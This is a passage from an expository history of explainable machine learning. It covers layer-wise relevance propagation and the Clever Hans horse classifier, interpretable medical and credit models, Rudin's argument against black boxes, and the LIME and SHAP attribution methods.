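where *f*(*x*) is the network's score and *R*ₚ is the share, or relevance, of pixel *p*. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. The calculation starts with the whole score at the output and passes it down one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation:

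*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ.

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of input *i*, which is the activation of *i* multiplied by the weight of its connection to *j*. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1. The first input receives 3/4 of the 0.8, or 0.6, and the second receives 1/4, or 0.2. If the first input also receives 0.1 from another unit it feeds, its relevance is 0.7. The method then divides the 0.7 among that input's own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. Apart from small amounts absorbed by constants in the network's formulas, each layer's relevance adds up to the same total.

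The rule can produce very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. If the two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and the rule gives them relevances of 24 and −23.2. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a small number, ε, to the size of the denominator, which keeps the shares bounded but loses some relevance at each step. The other divides the relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, with weights α and β that sum to 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the positive input would receive 1.6 and the negative one −0.8.

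These choices affect the LRP heat map, and the requirement that relevance add up does not determine them, so the researcher has to select a rule. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints and state that different algorithms can satisfy them with different results. The Shapley value, by contrast, is the only division that meets its four conditions.

### The horse that was a copyright tag

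The best-known result from LRP came from comparing two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a deep network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that computes statistics about small patches of an image and passes them to a support vector machine. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) extended LRP to this older model.

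The two models seemed equally good at recognizing horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above the others, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network. But the network's heat maps highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted almost entirely the bottom-left corner, which contained a line of copyright text. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this source tag because they came from the same horse-themed online archive. The benchmark had been in use for years, and apparently nobody had noticed. Accuracy on the test pictures could not reveal the problem, since the same tag appeared in them and helped the model.

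A heat map only suggests that a model relies on something, so Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) edited the pictures to check. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into the corner of a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model had correctly said the original picture was not a horse, but it classified the edited one as a horse. Their title, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. A "Clever Hans" model similarly gives right answers for the wrong reason.

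The tag was an extreme case of the Fisher vector model's reliance on parts of the image outside the object. To recognise boats, the model relied on the water in the lower part of the picture, and boats that blocked the view of the water counted as evidence against "boat". It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's design and partly to its small, repetitive training set. The model computes separate statistics for different areas of the image, which makes it easy to learn to rely on a particular corner. The neural network, by contrast, had already learned from a larger and more varied set of pictures, including zebras and other relatives of the horse.

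*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) re-examines the same photographs with a method that also estimates how certain a heat map is. It reports high certainty that the watermark, along with the rider, contributed to the classification.

### Searching a whole dataset for shortcuts

Finding the tag took a person who looked at the right heat maps. To search thousands of them, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heat maps into groups that suggest different strategies:

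1. Compute an LRP heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups, and show a person the ones that stand out.

The third and fourth steps use the graph Laplacian, a matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* records which maps are linked and *D* records how many links each map has. If the maps fall into four groups with no links between them, exactly four of the matrix's eigenvalues are zero. If a few links connect the groups, those four eigenvalues are close to zero, and the jump to the fifth still shows how many groups there are.

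SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's heat maps for horse pictures. In one group, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other equipment from riding events. In the other two, it lay on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. Grouping the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, because it covers so few pixels.

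SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed the more reliable of the two models. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had extended wide photographs by copying the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain strips of blue sky, and the network had learned to treat the strips as evidence of an aeroplane. The team had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye.

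They confirmed the finding by filling the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the average aeroplane score most and sky blue lowered it least, with mirror images of the photograph and random plain colours in between. Adding sky-blue strips to pictures of other things raised their aeroplane scores, especially when the strips were at the top and bottom. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, but Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the shortcut could cause false alarms if somebody pointed a camera at an empty sky.

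Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to networks that play Atari games. One that played pinball better than people do had learned to score by nudging the table, and the heat maps showed no relevance on the flippers. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, LRP marked the ball, then the paddle and finally the tunnel that the trained network digs through the wall. Gradient maps were brightest around the ball, where moving it would change the score most, and showed nothing for the tunnel. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that LRP is clearer, but they judged the maps partly by how well the maps matched a person's understanding of the game, which tests plausibility. *Analyzing Classifiers* had tested faithfulness by scrambling regions in order of their relevance, which lowered the Fisher vector model's score faster than scrambling them in random order. That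 test is easy to pass, and from 2018 other researchers introduced harder ones, such as checking whether a heat map changes when the network's weights are randomised.

### Clever Hans in models trained without labels

The horse classifier had learned from labelled pictures for a single task. Many later systems build on a foundation model, which learns from a huge collection without task-specific labels. It turns each image into a list of numbers that other classifiers can use, so a shortcut in the foundation model can spread to all of them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts using BiLRP, an extension of LRP that splits a model's similarity score for two images among pairs of features, one from each image.

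Their first case was the detection of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They combined 2,597 older scans of patients without the disease, from the US National Institutes of Health, with 535 scans from a public GitHub collection that included the COVID-19 cases. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified all the older scans correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the GitHub scans that showed no COVID-19. BiLRP suggested that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar because both had text printed on them, and that this reliance on text made it hard for the classifier to separate the GitHub scans with COVID-19 from those without it.

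General-purpose models had similar faults. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text, rated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP identified types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded more to the people holding fish than to the fish. On pictures that all contained people, SimCLR's accuracy at telling fish apart fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, and Barlow Twins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. These losses were modest, much smaller than the failure on the X-rays, but ordinary test scores had not revealed them.

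Kauffmann and colleagues present this as the first evidence that the effect is widespread in unsupervised learning. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported it in one branch of the field, the detection of unusual images. Every model in that study relied on a shortcut in at least some cases.

### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map shows where a model found evidence in an image, but not what the model detected there. This hardly mattered for the source tag, because nothing in the corner of the picture could be a legitimate sign of a horse. It matters much more when the relevance falls on the object itself. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, both models had relevance on the sheep in pictures of sheep. The paper concluded that the Fisher vector model used the texture of the wool and the network used the animal's outline. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the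 maps themselves showed only where the relevance fell. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this subjectivity a major limitation of visualisation, since the people who interpret the pictures are usually the ones who invented the method.

Kauffmann and colleagues describe a factory-inspection model that failed even though its heat maps highlighted mostly the right places. The model compared a photograph of a product, such as a bottle or a pill, with photographs of flawless ones. The heat maps put much of the relevance on the actual defects and some on the background. When the researchers also divided the relevance by fineness of detail, they saw that the background part came mostly from very fine detail, which had nothing to do with defects. They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail away, and the share of defective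 products that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal explanation would recover the whole causal chain from input to output, that no method could yet do this, and that pixel scores are a "reduced" form of explanation. By 2020 this reduced form was being used as a definition. Das and Rad describe an explanation of a deep network as generally a map of the same shape as the input, with a score for each pixel of an image or each word of a text. Such a map cannot state a rule linking the facts to the conclusion, as MYCIN did when a doctor typed WHY.

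## A pneumonia model that doctors could read, and the case against black boxes, 2015–2020

Shortcuts like the copyright tag are more dangerous when a model helps decide who gets medical care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one from a mid-1990s US project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) The project's researchers still judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

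Their reason came from a third method in the project, which learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used this pattern to decide on admissions, they would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

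The network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have fixed that, for instance by leaving patients with asthma out of the training data, but they were more worried about patterns they had not found. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight and change it. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) argued that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would not be safe until an expert could understand and edit it.

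### Reading and editing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets with a more flexible kind of readable model. Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, so every extra year of age adds the same amount to the risk score. A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each feature a curve, so a year can matter more at 80 than at 40. Their version, GA2M, also has terms for some pairs of features:

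log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here β₀ sets the baseline, *f*ⱼ is the curve for feature *j*, and *f*ᵢⱼ is a term for features *i* and *j* together, which the researchers draw as a heat map. To follow a prediction, a doctor reads the patient's score from each graph and adds these scores to the baseline. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the other terms sum to zero, the total is −0.85, and the risk of death is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or about 30%.

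The computer builds the curves from many shallow decision trees. It first fits the best model it can without pairs of features, then ranks all the pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors and keeps the top few. The pneumonia data had 46 features, which make 1,035 pairs, and the computer kept ten. One pair was age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, while among the others the risk rose with age. Two separate curves could not have shown this.

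The dataset covered 14,199 patients, and the new model also found that asthma lowered the risk. This time the pattern had its own graph, which an expert could delete or redraw so that asthma raised the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the model's predictions. An expert who redraws the graph has to choose its height, because the right height cannot be learned from data in which most of the patients with asthma had received intensive care.

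The graphs also exposed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk as well, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120, and the researchers found no patients with recorded rates in that range. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered every normal rate as 0.

Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of several models on this task and on a second one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

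| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

GA2M had the highest AUC for pneumonia deaths and was about level with LogitBoost on readmission. The differences for pneumonia are small, though, and the table has no neural network. The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with GA2M.

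The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read as graphs, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a patient's risk and discussed the top six for three patients. These were local explanations, like the feature attributions that other researchers produced for black boxes, except that the scores were the actual terms the model added up to make its prediction. Caruana and colleagues reported no experiment with doctors, so their claim that doctors could read the model rests on the model's form. They also warned against interpreting the graphs causally, since adding or removing a feature can change the curves of features correlated with it.

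### Short lists of rules

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, went back to the if-then rules of the expert systems, but learned them from data. Their example was the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors usually estimated it with CHADS₂, a score that adds up points for five risk factors. The researchers used insurance records of 12,586 patients, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year, and more than 4,000 features. One of the lists they obtained was this:

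| First line that fits the patient | Risk of stroke within a year |
| --- | --- |
| Paralysed on one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Earlier "mini-stroke" | 23.8% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% |
| Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

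Only the first matching line counts, so the 4.6% applies to people of 70 or under with none of the conditions above it.

Older methods usually built such lists greedily, one rule at a time, so a bad early choice could spoil the rest. Bayesian Rule Lists, as Letham and colleagues call their method, compares whole lists:

1. Collect every condition, and every pair of conditions, that holds for at least 10% of the patients. This gave about 2,200 candidates.
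2. Set a preference for short lists, in this case about three rules with one condition each.
3. Search at random, as Schetinin and colleagues did with decision trees, by adding, removing or moving one rule at a time.
4. Among the lists of typical length and complexity, take the one that is most probable given the data and the preference.

The chosen lists had an average AUC of 0.756, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂, 0.767 for logistic regression and 0.774 for random forests. Averaging over all the lists from the search raised the AUC to 0.775, but nobody could read the averaged model. Schetinin and colleagues had faced the same choice in 2007 when they picked one decision tree out of many.

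### Why an explanation must sometimes be wrong

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, helped develop these rule lists and later made a general case against explaining black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), published in a journal in 2019, she argues that decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment should use readable models instead.

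The central argument is that if an explanation matched a black box completely, it would be a readable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. For example, if an applicant sees only a surrogate that agrees with the bank's network 90% of the time, they cannot tell whether their own case is among the other 10%.

Even a surrogate that matches all of a model's predictions may compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula, which US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) partly reconstructed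 the score. It seemed to depend on age along a curve, whereas ProPublica had assumed a straight line. After subtracting the curve, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily use race. They did not conclude that COMPAS was fair. A model that used only age would be just as unfair by ProPublica's measure.

Rudin's argument is strongest against surrogate models, which are what Rudin means by explanations. A gradient or a Shapley value can be exactly right about what it measures and still leave out most of the model. Rudin treats this incompleteness as a separate fault and illustrates it with two heat maps of one photograph of a dog, in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

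An unreliable explanation can still be useful to an engineer who can test it. Heat maps led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the copyright tag in the horse pictures, and they confirmed the finding by editing the pictures. A defendant or someone refused a loan has no way to test an explanation like this, and Rudin's case is mainly about decisions that affect such people.

### COMPAS and the FICO challenge

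Rudin's best-known evidence is a rule list that fits on a few lines. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is:

- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS learned the list from records in Broward County, Florida, by minimising

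(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to be included. CORELS eliminates large groups of lists at once, so it can prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, lists of this kind were right about new cases 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, most questionnaires will contain at least one error.

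Experts had designed COMPAS by hand, however, and Rudin thinks that people could read it if its owner published the formula. The comparison therefore shows that keeping the formula secret did not make the predictions more accurate, but it is weaker evidence that simple models can match complicated ones. Rudin does cite other studies in which readable and standard methods predicted reoffending about equally well. The rule lists were no fairer than COMPAS, since both wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black people than for white people.

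The FICO challenge was a better test of complexity. In 2018 FICO, a US credit-scoring company, released data on borrowers, about half of whom had defaulted, with 23 features for each. Rudin writes that the company told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. FICO described the task as building accurate and explainable models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), the entry from Rudin's team, says only that the guidelines did not necessarily require a model that was readable as a whole.

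They built one anyway, a model that sorts the features into ten groups, such as missed payments and length of credit history. Each group has its own table of points. For example, an outside risk estimate below 64 adds 1.799 points, and one above 80 subtracts 1.094. The model turns each group's total into a probability of default and combines the ten probabilities in a weighted sum. The team also constrained the points so that, for instance, a longer credit history could never count against a borrower.

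A later paper from the team, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), reports an accuracy of 73.8% for this model, 73.2% for XGBoost and 73.1% for the best neural network, with no significant difference between them. The black boxes reached these accuracies only after the team had divided the features into ranges. On the original numbers, XGBoost fell to 70.9% and none of the neural networks reached 70%, so preparing the data mattered more than the choice of model. Rudin has complained that researchers tune their own methods more carefully than their rivals', and this comparison may have the same problem.

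A team from IBM won the competition, which FICO judged by how useful the explanations were to a data scientist and how long they took to go through. The Duke team won a separate prize. Chen and colleagues admit that they may have served FICO's customers better than they served FICO, since a company that sells scores may prefer a secret formula. Because of this incentive, Rudin proposes a rule that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable model would be.

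### DARPA's chart and the accuracy trade-off

Many researchers assumed that readable models had to be less accurate. Caruana and colleagues begin their paper by saying that this is often true, and DARPA, whose XAI programme began in 2017, drew a chart that ranks deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees the opposite. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, see an apparent "inherent tension" between the two qualities and call the chart "notional".

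Rudin objects that no data lie behind DARPA's chart and that its axes have no units. A fair comparison would also not set a decision-tree method from 1984 against a neural network from 2018. Rudin further objects that the chart assumes a fixed dataset, while analysts normally look at their results, correct the data and train again. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so they cannot know what they would lose by using one. DARPA was less committed to the trade-off than its chart suggests. Developing better readable models was one of its three research strategies, and Gunning and Aha give Bayesian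 rule lists as an early example.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin only suspects that such sets are often large, based on how often very different algorithms perform similarly.

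This reasoning works best when the features already mean something, as income and age do. Photographs and text are harder, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. For photographs, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of an image with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. But ordinary network layers still compute the similarity scores, so a user learns that two patches match but not why. For text, nobody has built a readable model that can do the work of a large language model.

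Readable models can also be hard to build. Rudin concedes that they need expert knowledge and difficult computation, and mentions a colleague who spent months trying to construct a medical score by hand. But she argues that in high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed model is worth an analyst's time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

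A readable model can also mislead its readers. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan and colleagues trained additive models with different algorithms and found that equally accurate models could have contradictory curves. Models that used only a few features could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) addresses a problem that arises when there are more than two possible outcomes. The probabilities then depend only on the differences between the outcomes' scores, so adding the same curve to every outcome's score changes the graphs without changing any prediction. The paper proposes a standard way to choose among the equivalent versions.

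These contradictory curves show a drawback of the Rashomon set, the many different models that are about equally accurate. Rudin counts this variety as an advantage, because an expert can choose the model that makes most sense. But if two equally accurate models disagree about how risk changes with age, a doctor who reads one learns what that model does and not necessarily anything about patients. The expert may also prefer the curve that confirms what they already believe.

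### Additive models against black boxes since 2020

Even a neural network can be readable if each part of it has only one input. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, trained a separate small network for each feature and added up the outputs. The weights of these networks are unreadable, but a graph of each network's output against its single input shows everything that network does. On a dataset of deaths in intensive care, the model scored 0.830, close to the 0.832 of an unrestricted neural network and below the 0.844 of XGBoost. On Californian house prices, its typical error was 14% larger than the unrestricted network's. Location probably explains much of that gap, since identifying a place takes both latitude and longitude, and the model has no terms for pairs of features.

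*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that additive models lose accuracy when many features interact but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. In a test of screening for heart disease, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found an explainable boosting machine, a descendant of Caruana's models, equivalent to nearly all the other models tested. It scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for the best black box in the main comparison. It also processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while that black box took 19 minutes.

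Simpler readable models can do much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression came within 0.02 of XGBoost, a black box, on one dataset, but scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974 on another. On that second dataset, a single decision tree scored 0.932 and the paper's own readable network scored 0.955, so the readable models differed far more from each other than the best of them did from XGBoost.

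Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one without separate training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that one of them, TabPFN, averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that a newer version beat CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Credit was one of the fields where Rudin saw no need for a black box, but an additive model that only matches boosted trees would now often be slightly less accurate than the best black box. Some researchers are trying to close this gap with readable foundation models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) cites Rudin's argument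 as a motive and describes an earlier attempt, GAMformer, which produces all the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

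## LIME and SHAP explain any model from outside, 2016–2017

An additive model or a short list of rules can suit a loan application with 23 features, but every word in a message is a feature, and there may be hundreds. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argued that readable models with five or ten features were unsuitable for text. They wanted to let people keep whichever model worked best and explain its predictions one at a time. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a small linear model as a local surrogate. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works the same way on a random forest as on a neural network.

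### How LIME works

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person would recognise, whatever features the model itself uses. In a message the parts are words, and in a photograph they are "super-pixels", patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME can switch each part off by deleting the word or turning the patch grey. It then works as follows:

1. Make several thousand copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
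2. Run the black box on every copy and record its score.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original, so that a copy missing one word counts for more than a copy missing most of them.
4. Pick a small number of parts, *K*, that best account for the scores. LIME does this with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero.
5. Fit a weight to each of the chosen parts by least squares. These weights are the explanation.

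In symbols, the explanation of an input *x* is

ξ(*x*) = arg min [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ], over all simple models *g*,

where *f* is the black box and Ω(*g*) penalises complexity, in practice by ruling out any *g* with more than *K* weights. The first term measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*:

*L* = Σ πₓ(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]².

The sum runs over the copies. Each copy appears as *z*, the form the black box accepts, and as *z*′, a list of ones and zeros showing which parts are on or off. The closeness weight is πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows.

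Suppose a classifier gives a message a score of 0.80 for being from an atheism newsgroup. The score falls to 0.35 without the word "Posting", rises to 0.90 without "faith" and is 0.45 without either. The equation 0.45 + 0.45 × Posting − 0.10 × faith reproduces all four scores, so LIME would report +0.45 for "Posting" and −0.10 for "faith". In a longer message, no linear equation fits every copy, and the closeness weights determine which copies LIME's equation fits best.

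These numbers are invented, but the "Posting" example is real. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a support vector machine that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one message, the words it relied on most included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Like the copyright tag in the horse pictures, the word helped on test data from the same source but would be useless elsewhere.

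Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Dividing the input into parts may not capture what the model does. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible. The model may also be so irregular, even close to the input, that no linear equation imitates it well. LIME can at least measure the second problem by checking how well its equation matches the model's outputs on the copies.

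### The husky and the wolf

The researchers tested LIME's faithfulness on readable classifiers that used at most ten words for any one prediction, so they could check its explanations against the words actually used. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average, far more than the gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues.

They then tested whether explanations helped people choose between two classifiers. One was trained on the original newsgroup messages, the other on a version with many of the misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on held-out messages (94.0% to 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages about religion (57.3% to 69.0%). Crowd workers without machine learning expertise compared explanations from both, and most picked the one that did better on the web pages. LIME helped them more than a simpler method that deletes words one by one, though most workers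 also chose correctly with that method. In another test, workers removed words that looked irrelevant. After three rounds, each under four minutes, the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages.

The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

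The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

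| | Before the explanations | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that LIME can make a gross fault obvious to people who know what such faults look like. But no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and nearly half the students had already mentioned the snow. Every student also saw a bad classifier, so the experiment could not show whether the explanations would have lowered trust in a good one too.

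### SHAP and the three properties

LIME's designers had chosen its closeness weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived a different set of weights from general principles. They started from the observation, which they had first made in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), that several existing methods produce explanations of the same form:

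*g*(*z*′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ *z*′ᵢ.

Here *z*′ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, φᵢ is the feature's attribution, and φ₀ is the score when every feature is missing. Six methods fit this description: LIME, LRP, DeepLIFT (a method for neural networks related to LRP) and three methods based on the Shapley value, including the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Lundberg and Lee then set out three properties that such an explanation should have:

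- Local accuracy: φ₀ and the attributions add up to the model's score for this input.
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall.

Lundberg and Lee used a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young to prove that only the Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual weights therefore violates local accuracy, consistency or both. For example, a refused applicant's LIME weights may not add up to the applicant's score. Lundberg and Lee called their own attributions SHAP values, for Shapley additive explanations.

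The second theorem shows how to get these values from LIME's regression. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weight with

π(*z*′) = (*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*) ],

where *M* is the number of features, *s* is the number present in the copy, and C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* features from *M*. With four features, a copy with one or three present has a weight of 0.25, and a copy with two present has 0.125. LIME favours copies with nearly everything present, whereas this formula gives equal weight to copies with nearly everything missing. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are missing, which forces the equation to match the model exactly in those two cases.

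The earlier two-feature example provides a check. The expected score was 0.2 with neither feature known, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The infinite weights fix φ₀ at 0.2 and make the two attributions add up to 0.7. Within that constraint, the regression fits the attributions as closely as possible to 0.3 and 0.1, the rises that A and B produce alone. Those rises add up to only 0.4, so least squares adds half of the missing 0.3 to each, giving the Shapley values, 0.45 and 0.25.

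Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, estimates every attribution at once with a single regression. In tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than the older sampling method to reach similar accuracy. In two small surveys, SHAP also matched how people divided credit more closely than the alternatives did.

The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide the score once the model's output is known for every subset of features. It does not define the output when a feature is missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected score given the known features. If an applicant earns £30,000 and the debts are unknown, the bank should average the model's score over the debts of people who earn about £30,000. That average is hard to estimate, so Kernel SHAP usually averages over everybody's debts, as if debt and income were unrelated.

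### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, three researchers at Google, also argued from axioms that year in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), but arrived at a different method. They wanted to fix a known weakness of the gradient, which is zero wherever a score is flat. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Their first axiom, sensitivity, requires a non-zero attribution in such a case. Their second axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for two networks that always give the same outputs. LRP and DeepLIFT fail the second axiom because their results depend on how the network's layers are arranged.

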